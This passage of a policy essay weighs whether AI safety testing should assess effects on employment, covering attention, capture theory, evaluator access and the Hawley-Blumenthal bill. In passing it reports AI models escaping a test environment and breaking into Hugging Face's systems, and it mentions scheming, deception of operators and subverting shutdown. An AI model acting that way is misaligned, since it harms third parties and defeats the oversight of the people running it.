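A pass would still mean that the model had passed the tests for catastrophic abilities, but it would also misleadingly suggest that workers had nothing to fear, which no existing test can establish. If mass layoffs followed, the public might trust the assessor less on pathogens too.

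Assessors can avoid these problems by reporting each domain separately, as OpenAI already does when it rates a model's biological and cybersecurity capabilities. They can also say what they left out. In its report on GPT-5, METR said it had not assessed misuse, weapons, persuasion or the effects of widespread use in society, so readers have no reason to take the report as a verdict on employment.

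Separate ratings don't help if a law makes release depend on all of them. A developer whose model was blocked would know the reason, but the model would be blocked just the same whether it could help make a pathogen or automate invoice processing. Developers might then lobby to weaken the whole requirement, including the parts on catastrophes that they would otherwise accept.

### Competition for attention

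The claim about attention has the least evidence. No published study seems to have tested whether executives and officials who decide on AI models take catastrophic risks less seriously when the same document also covers jobs.

Officials' actions in 2026 suggest that recent events influence them more than forecasts do. IFP recounts that the White House hastily set up a task force on cyberattacks after Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at carrying them out, although experts had warned of such models for more than a year. In July, Obernolte argued for more funding for the American centre by citing OpenAI's disclosure that week that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

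If officials respond mainly to recent events, job losses could get more of their attention than pandemics in any report that covers both. Employment figures come out every month, and voters know people who have been laid off. No pandemic has ever begun with a chatbot, and the purpose of testing is to prevent one.

But a wider scope might draw more attention to catastrophic risks. A senator who cares mostly about jobs might open a safety report for its chapter on them and then read the chapter on pathogens. Hawley and Blumenthal's interest in both subjects makes this plausible, though a senator could just as easily read only the chapter on jobs.

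There is better evidence that governments have too few people able to read such reports. IFP says that policymakers seldom receive briefings on advanced AI because the government lacks experts to give them, and that many important questions go unanswered. AP reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A jobs chapter would add to the work of these few people if it went to them, but not if it went to a labour ministry.

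Within a company, the effect of a wider scope depends largely on what executives have to do with the results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that a few named people have the authority to stop a release and answer for the consequences. If release also depended on the expected effects on jobs, those people would have to decide before every launch how much demand might grow in dozens of occupations, which economists disagree about. They would then have less time to review the evidence on cyberattacks.

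The objection therefore applies to gating and to reporting that uses staff, computing power or meetings needed for catastrophe tests. It does not apply to listing or to reporting by a separate team.

### The opposite complaint

Some people think catastrophes already get too much of the available effort. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that anyone can use, makes this case in *EU AI Act* (2024) against the first draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It complained that most of the draft's six categories of systemic risk were remote or speculative. It described biological and similar weapons as a remote concern and said that loss of control had no clear definition or threat model. It thought only cyberattack and large-scale discrimination were better grounded, and it had questions about those too.

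Hugging Face warned that putting so much effort into these categories would leave risks with better evidence under-resourced. It was most worried about companies putting immature AI into essential services. For example, if AI-written code failed in software that thousands of organisations use, it could cause an outage like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused worldwide in 2024.

It also argued that the choice of categories favoured large developers, whose safety policies already focused on those categories. Smaller companies could share the work of preventing a well-understood harm, but where scientists disagree about how a harm would occur, each company would have to work out its own defences. People outside the industry would also find it harder to get their concerns recognised.

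Some of these judgements now look wrong. Loss of control is much harder to call speculative since OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In one study that CSIS describes, novices who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial of practical laboratory work with 153 people, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a series of steps.

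Hugging Face's comments give only limited support to advocates of assessing AI's effects on jobs. It proposed three groups of risks instead, none of which concerns employment. It also objected to assessing a model's risks without considering where people use it, which would count against a pre-release test for job losses. It wanted independent researchers to study systemic risks using information from developers, so for jobs, the developers' role would amount to reporting.

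Its argument does expose a gap in the case against a wider scope. If resources are fixed, a week spent testing for pathogen risks also takes time from other risks. Defenders of the present scope therefore have to show that tests for catastrophes are a better use of the time, not just that a jobs domain would take time away from them. They can usually show this for a danger that could kill millions of people and that a developer can do something about.

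### A separate team for economic effects

Anthropic already studies how people use Claude for work, separately from its tests for dangerous capabilities. Its Economic Index, launched in February 2025, uses software to sort anonymised conversations with Claude by occupational task. Anthropic publishes the results and data that outsiders can analyse. The Stanford economists used this data in their study of young workers.

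This arrangement avoids most of the problems that the objection predicts. The people who assess economic disruption don't need to know anything about pathogens, and they don't need access to models before release because they work with records of models already in use. Nobody has to combine their findings with the results of a weapons test.

The drawback is that the findings have no formal influence on releases. A model's first usage data arrive after the decision to release it. Anthropic could consider them when deciding whether to release the next model, but its safety policy doesn't require it to. If the Index showed that customers had switched from using Claude to help their accountants to using it to replace them, Anthropic could release a more capable model the next day without breaking its own rules.

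Advocates of gating would say that this makes the Index little more than a publication. For people who want only reporting, the separation does no harm as long as the findings reach someone who can act on them. For example, a developer could promise to notify labour ministries within a month if customers in an occupation sharply change how they use its models. That promise would take no time from the testers who work on pathogens.

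Lack of independence is a more serious problem, because Anthropic decides what the Index measures and publishes. The company has started to let outsiders check its safety work. Six METR employees have had access to its internal systems since October 2026, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings on risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is separately reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

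Outside evaluators' time is also scarce, since a thorough review of even one subject takes long. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data studying how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that a team of six would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

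OpenAI's outside assessors also divide the work by subject. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining only whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Asking such a team to cover employment as well would weaken its main work, so a review of economic effects would need its own specialists.

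Those specialists would also need different access. METR's employees at Anthropic can't see customer data, the data an economist would most want to examine. Unless Anthropic found a way to share it without exposing customers, outside economists would have to rely on Anthropic's summaries.

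## Whether including jobs exposes safety testing to political capture

Whoever controls the evidence on AI and jobs has some influence over what governments do about it. A company that summarises its own customers' data can make automation look milder than it is. A government office would answer to ministers, who may want good news before an election or an excuse to punish a company they dislike.

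Political capture occurs when an interest group, a politician or a regulated firm turns a public or technical process to its own advantage. Critics fear that including jobs would make safety testing a much more attractive target for capture. A finding about jobs could affect the income of millions of people, and it would be easy to distort because the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Distrust of the jobs findings could then spread to the tests for pathogens.

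### Good causes and private interests

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where more farmers owned them, and where railways carried freight over longer distances, on which lorries offered little competition. Neither factor should have mattered if legislators had cared only about protecting the roads.

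Small groups can win such contests because each member has more at stake. Suppose a rule that delays a writing model saves 10,000 copywriters $5,000 each and costs 50 million customers $2 each. Customers lose $100 million to save copywriters $50 million. But a copywriter has good reason to write to her senator about $5,000, while hardly any customer will write about $2.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, observed in 1983 that such interests often get help from people with purely moral motives. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban that also made the bootleggers money.

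Yandle also discussed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, which are closer to the dispute about AI because jobs were at stake. New power stations could have met the existing limit on sulphur by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. The amendments required them to remove a percentage of the sulphur whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing expensive equipment called scrubbers. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining companies and the miners' union wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The new rule removed much of the reason for power stations to switch to western coal.

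A rule that a person must check an AI system's work might be good safety policy for a model that helps run a power grid, but purely job protection for one that writes product descriptions. An assessor responsible for both safety and employment would have less reason to distinguish safety policy from job protection.

But a rule is not wrong just because a private interest supports it. Cleaner air was worth having regardless of which coal sellers benefited. The theory predicts that the details of a rule will drift towards whatever suits the best-organised group, so the details deserve more attention than the cause the rule serves.

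### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Developers of these systems would have to take part and, when the energy secretary asked, hand over whatever the programme needed. This could include code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves). A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident" and report the results to its developer. Within 360 days, the secretary would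 have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The definition of an adverse incident covers jobs by including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It also covers loss of control, the risk that an adversary turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people who run it.

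The drafters defined other terms much more carefully. They list seven kinds of behaviour that amount to loss of control, from an AI breaking its designers' rules to subverting a shutdown, but they do not define a healthy labour market or say how much erosion is significant. Read literally, the "and" might even mean that civil liberties, competition and labour markets must all suffer before there is an incident, though the sponsors can hardly have intended that. The plan for Congress must also cover whether AI could threaten "economic competition (including in labor markets)". That is different from the health of the labour market, since competition for jobs can be fierce while wages fall.

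An energy secretary would therefore have to decide what counts as a significant erosion. One secretary could apply the term to a 2% fall in clerical employment, the next could dismiss a 20% fall, and neither would be misreading the law. The department is also an odd place to make that decision. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes its strengths as high-performance computing and national security research, neither of which helps in forecasting demand for clerical workers.

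How much political influence over a finding about jobs matters depends on what the secretary could do with that finding, and S. 2938 gives the secretary less power than some critics suppose. The bill has no pass mark. For jobs, it is a reporting rule, because a developer that takes part in the tests and supplies the required information may release its system however many jobs the testers conclude it will eliminate.

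*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the bill requires developers to submit their models for "testing and approval", but the bill's text does not mention approval. The article also quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". His description overstates what the bill provides, but it has some basis. The secretary decides what information is necessary, and the bill sets no limit on how long requests can continue, so a secretary who wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more.

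A blogger on industrial security makes a more careful version of this criticism in Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025). He accepts that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly become formal regulation. This is plausible because the bill requires the secretary's plan to recommend licensing requirements, among other measures. Under a later licensing law, an undefined finding about labour markets could become a reason to refuse to license a model.

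Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe have welcomed the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is a review by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The reviewer calls the bill "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks" and praises its attention to loss of control, weaponisation, infrastructure and scheming, but does not mention the clause on civil liberties, competition and labour markets. The reviewer's suggested improvements are about international coordination and earlier disclosure, before training or internal use.

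This is weak evidence against the objection, since a reviewer who cares a great deal about testing for catastrophes found nothing to oppose in the labour clause. But the reviewer also sees an advantage in the bill setting a precedent for imposing costs on AI development, and someone who wants development slowed has little reason to object to another clause that could slow it.

The bill had not reached a vote by the autumn of 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which is responsible for the bill, became a cosponsor in March, but warns that opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. At a hearing on 30 September, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Bills lapse when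 a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Threatened workers and firms

Workers whose jobs a new model threatens, and firms that would lose business to it, have an interest in a test that might delay it. A translation agency might gain more by persuading assessors that the model endangers employment than by competing with it. A translator can sincerely believe that mass unemployment is a grave harm and also want to keep her own job. She would then fill both roles in Bruce Yandle's account of regulation, the Baptist who supports a rule on moral grounds and the bootlegger who profits from it.

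Some occupations would have more influence over assessments than others. Dockworkers and film actors have strong unions, while most freelance copywriters have none. If assessors paid most attention to the occupations whose representatives came to hearings, their results would depend as much on how well workers were organised as on how much they were harmed.

People who have not yet been hired would have the least influence, and they bore most of the losses in the Stanford payroll data. A union of existing staff might reasonably press for a rule against dismissals, which would not help young applicants and could make firms even slower to hire. Hazra and colleagues, who want workers to have a role in making AI policy, would need a way to include people who are not yet workers.

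Unions might also find allies whose main concern is human survival. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, start from the idea that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive. Three other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win support for such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that the right kind of accident will happen in time. People may dismiss a small one as a fixable fault, and a very large one may come too late to learn from. Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about lost jobs instead.

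Some argue that if AI replaces workers quickly, many people will lose their jobs at once and see themselves as victims of the same shock. Unions can coordinate across borders better than the small groups that work on AI safety, and businesses threatened by AI might join them. Together they could demand a freeze on AI research to protect jobs, which would incidentally protect humanity from extinction.

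Slow automation would undermine Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy, because workers would find new jobs or blame themselves for not retraining, and governments could calm them with small concessions. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They therefore think the strategy might, in the short run, mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a basic income.

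They call such strategies ethically dubious at the very least, though less so than exploiting accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They admit that mass unemployment could itself raise the risk of catastrophe by increasing the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities, bringing authoritarians to power and heightening tension between states. The plan would also need some safety advocates to speed up automation while others organised the backlash. It might collapse if the public found out about it, and it has been published in a journal.

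The paper gives critics of a jobs domain a strong example of using a material interest to advance a moral cause. But it is poor evidence about the people who want effects on jobs assessed, because Sterri and Skjelbred do not propose adding jobs to safety tests. Early warnings from such tests would help labour ministries soften the disruption, which would undermine the strategy. The paper is more likely to harm reputations, because an opponent of all AI testing could quote it to argue that concern for workers is a pretext.

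### Politicians and the testers they oversee

Employment figures are among the most politically sensitive numbers a government publishes. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it released weak job figures, claiming without evidence that someone had rigged them. The bureau has existed since the 1880s and publishes its methods. A young testing institute would have far less standing to defend its work, and its forecasts of how many jobs a new model will eliminate would be easier to attack than the bureau's figures.

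Governments have already changed what their AI testers work on. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and ended its work on bias and free speech. That June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign AI systems.

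Neither institute had a jobs domain, so employment cannot explain these changes. Testers are exposed to politics whatever they cover. The British case also gives some reason to doubt that a contested subject causes the others to be cut, because the institute lost its social topics and kept its tests for weapons and cyberattack. But ministers cut the topics that looked most political, and a jobs domain would have been an obvious candidate for removal.

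The campaign for S. 2938 shows how a broad definition lets politicians argue for a bill on different grounds at different times. In the bill's press release, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley lists labour protections alongside national security and civil liberties, and Blumenthal mentions threats to labour markets. Reason reports that Hawley said on X that Congress could not let American jobs take a back seat to AI. But a memo about the bill gave loss of control and weaponisation as its examples, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

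A year later, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that AI agents had by then broken into the systems of Hugging Face and others, and that the senators warned of the havoc such agents could cause. Coalitions normally form by appealing to several groups. This would become capture if the labour clause later diverted testers from catastrophic risks, but so far concern about hacking has done more than concern about unemployment to sustain support for the bill.

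Bills that would let the government block a model's release have left out jobs. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. The bill would have the National Security Agency examine models before release for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

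*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a similar division. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Help for workers comes in separate proposals, such as Senator Mark Warner's fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their staff. American legislators seem to be arriving at roughly the arrangement that critics of a jobs domain recommend.

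*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. Most legislation needs 60 votes, so even if Democrats all voted together, they would need four Republicans. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, while the office of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, wants comprehensive legislation that also covers workers and consumers. If insisting on including jobs lost those four votes, the Senate might not pass testing for catastrophic risks either.

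But a narrow bill can also fail. According to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, people involved thought in September 2026 that a bill by Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. A labour clause may also attract some Republicans, since Hawley has broken with much of his party over AI and often talks about jobs. It is unclear whether the clause in S. 2938 has gained or lost votes.

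### AI developers

Solender quotes a post in which Trump dismissed the dangers of AI and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that industry leaders call for regulation when they can afford to comply with it and their competitors can't.

A compulsory jobs assessment could put small developers at a disadvantage. If it cost $5 million per model, assessing one model would take 0.025% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, and 5% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. S. 2938 reduces this problem by covering only systems above its computing threshold, which few small companies could afford to train.

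Large developers might gain more from influence over what the assessment measures. Suppose people use a model to support their own work in 520 of 1,000 sessions and hand over whole tasks in the other 480. Suppose also that each session in which they hand over a task produces three times as much work. The developer could truthfully announce either that 52% of sessions support workers or that the model has automated 73% of the work. A law that required usage reports but did not specify the measure would leave that choice to the company.

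Developers also employ some of the economists who study AI's economic effects. In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months. People close to the company told Wired that it had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. One departing economist wrote to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work. Much of the account comes from unnamed sources, and it does not establish that OpenAI suppressed a particular result. But outsiders could not check, and they would have the same problem if a law left developers to measure job losses.

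OpenAI openly seeks to influence legislation. According to Gold, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in September 2026, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he listed the company's aims as including mandatory national requirements and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would probably not volunteer to slow its own progress unless it expected them to slow down more.

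### Who gains when jobs are left out

Excluding jobs from a safety institute's tests also serves particular interests, since it spares developers from producing figures that could support a tax on automation. Hugging Face made a related complaint that the risk categories in Europe's draft code suited the largest companies. Advocates of a jobs domain can fairly say that the current list of domains also reflects somebody's interests, and that its defenders raise concerns about politics only when someone proposes to change it.

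The public worries about AI's effect on jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the AI experts surveyed. In one exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. The exit poll did not single out jobs, and voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres on the same day, so many voters may have had data centres in mind instead.

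An institute that publishes detailed work on pathogens and nothing on job losses, the harm most people expect from AI, may look as if it serves the industry. If it does, few voters will object when a minister wants to cut its budget. This is a good argument for having someone in government study AI and employment. It is a weaker argument for giving the task to the people who test AI for pathogen risks, because a labour ministry's report could reassure the same voters. Widespread worry also doesn't make forecasts more reliable, and an institute that published weak ones to please the public would lose its standing too.

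Every assessment domain is open to some capture. Testers of cyber capabilities help decide which customers get a model's full abilities, and security companies stand to gain or lose money from those decisions. The usual protection is to limit officials' discretion. Statistical offices, for example, fix their methods and publication dates in advance so that a minister cannot quietly hold back a bad figure. These rules did not keep the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in her job, but the bureau's next report after she left also contained weak jobs figures.

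Rules of this kind protect a published number much better than they protect a decision about whether a company may sell its product. In the BST dispute, the scientific evidence was public, but ministers still put off a final decision for almost ten years. The danger of capture is therefore a strong reason against gating. It applies to reporting only where a politician or a developer controls the figures, and it hardly applies to listing.

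Hawley and Blumenthal could answer most of the objection with modest changes to their bill. They could define harm to labour markets as precisely as they define loss of control, and have the Bureau of Labor Statistics assess it and publish the results on a fixed date. They could also bar the energy secretary from delaying a model to collect economic data.
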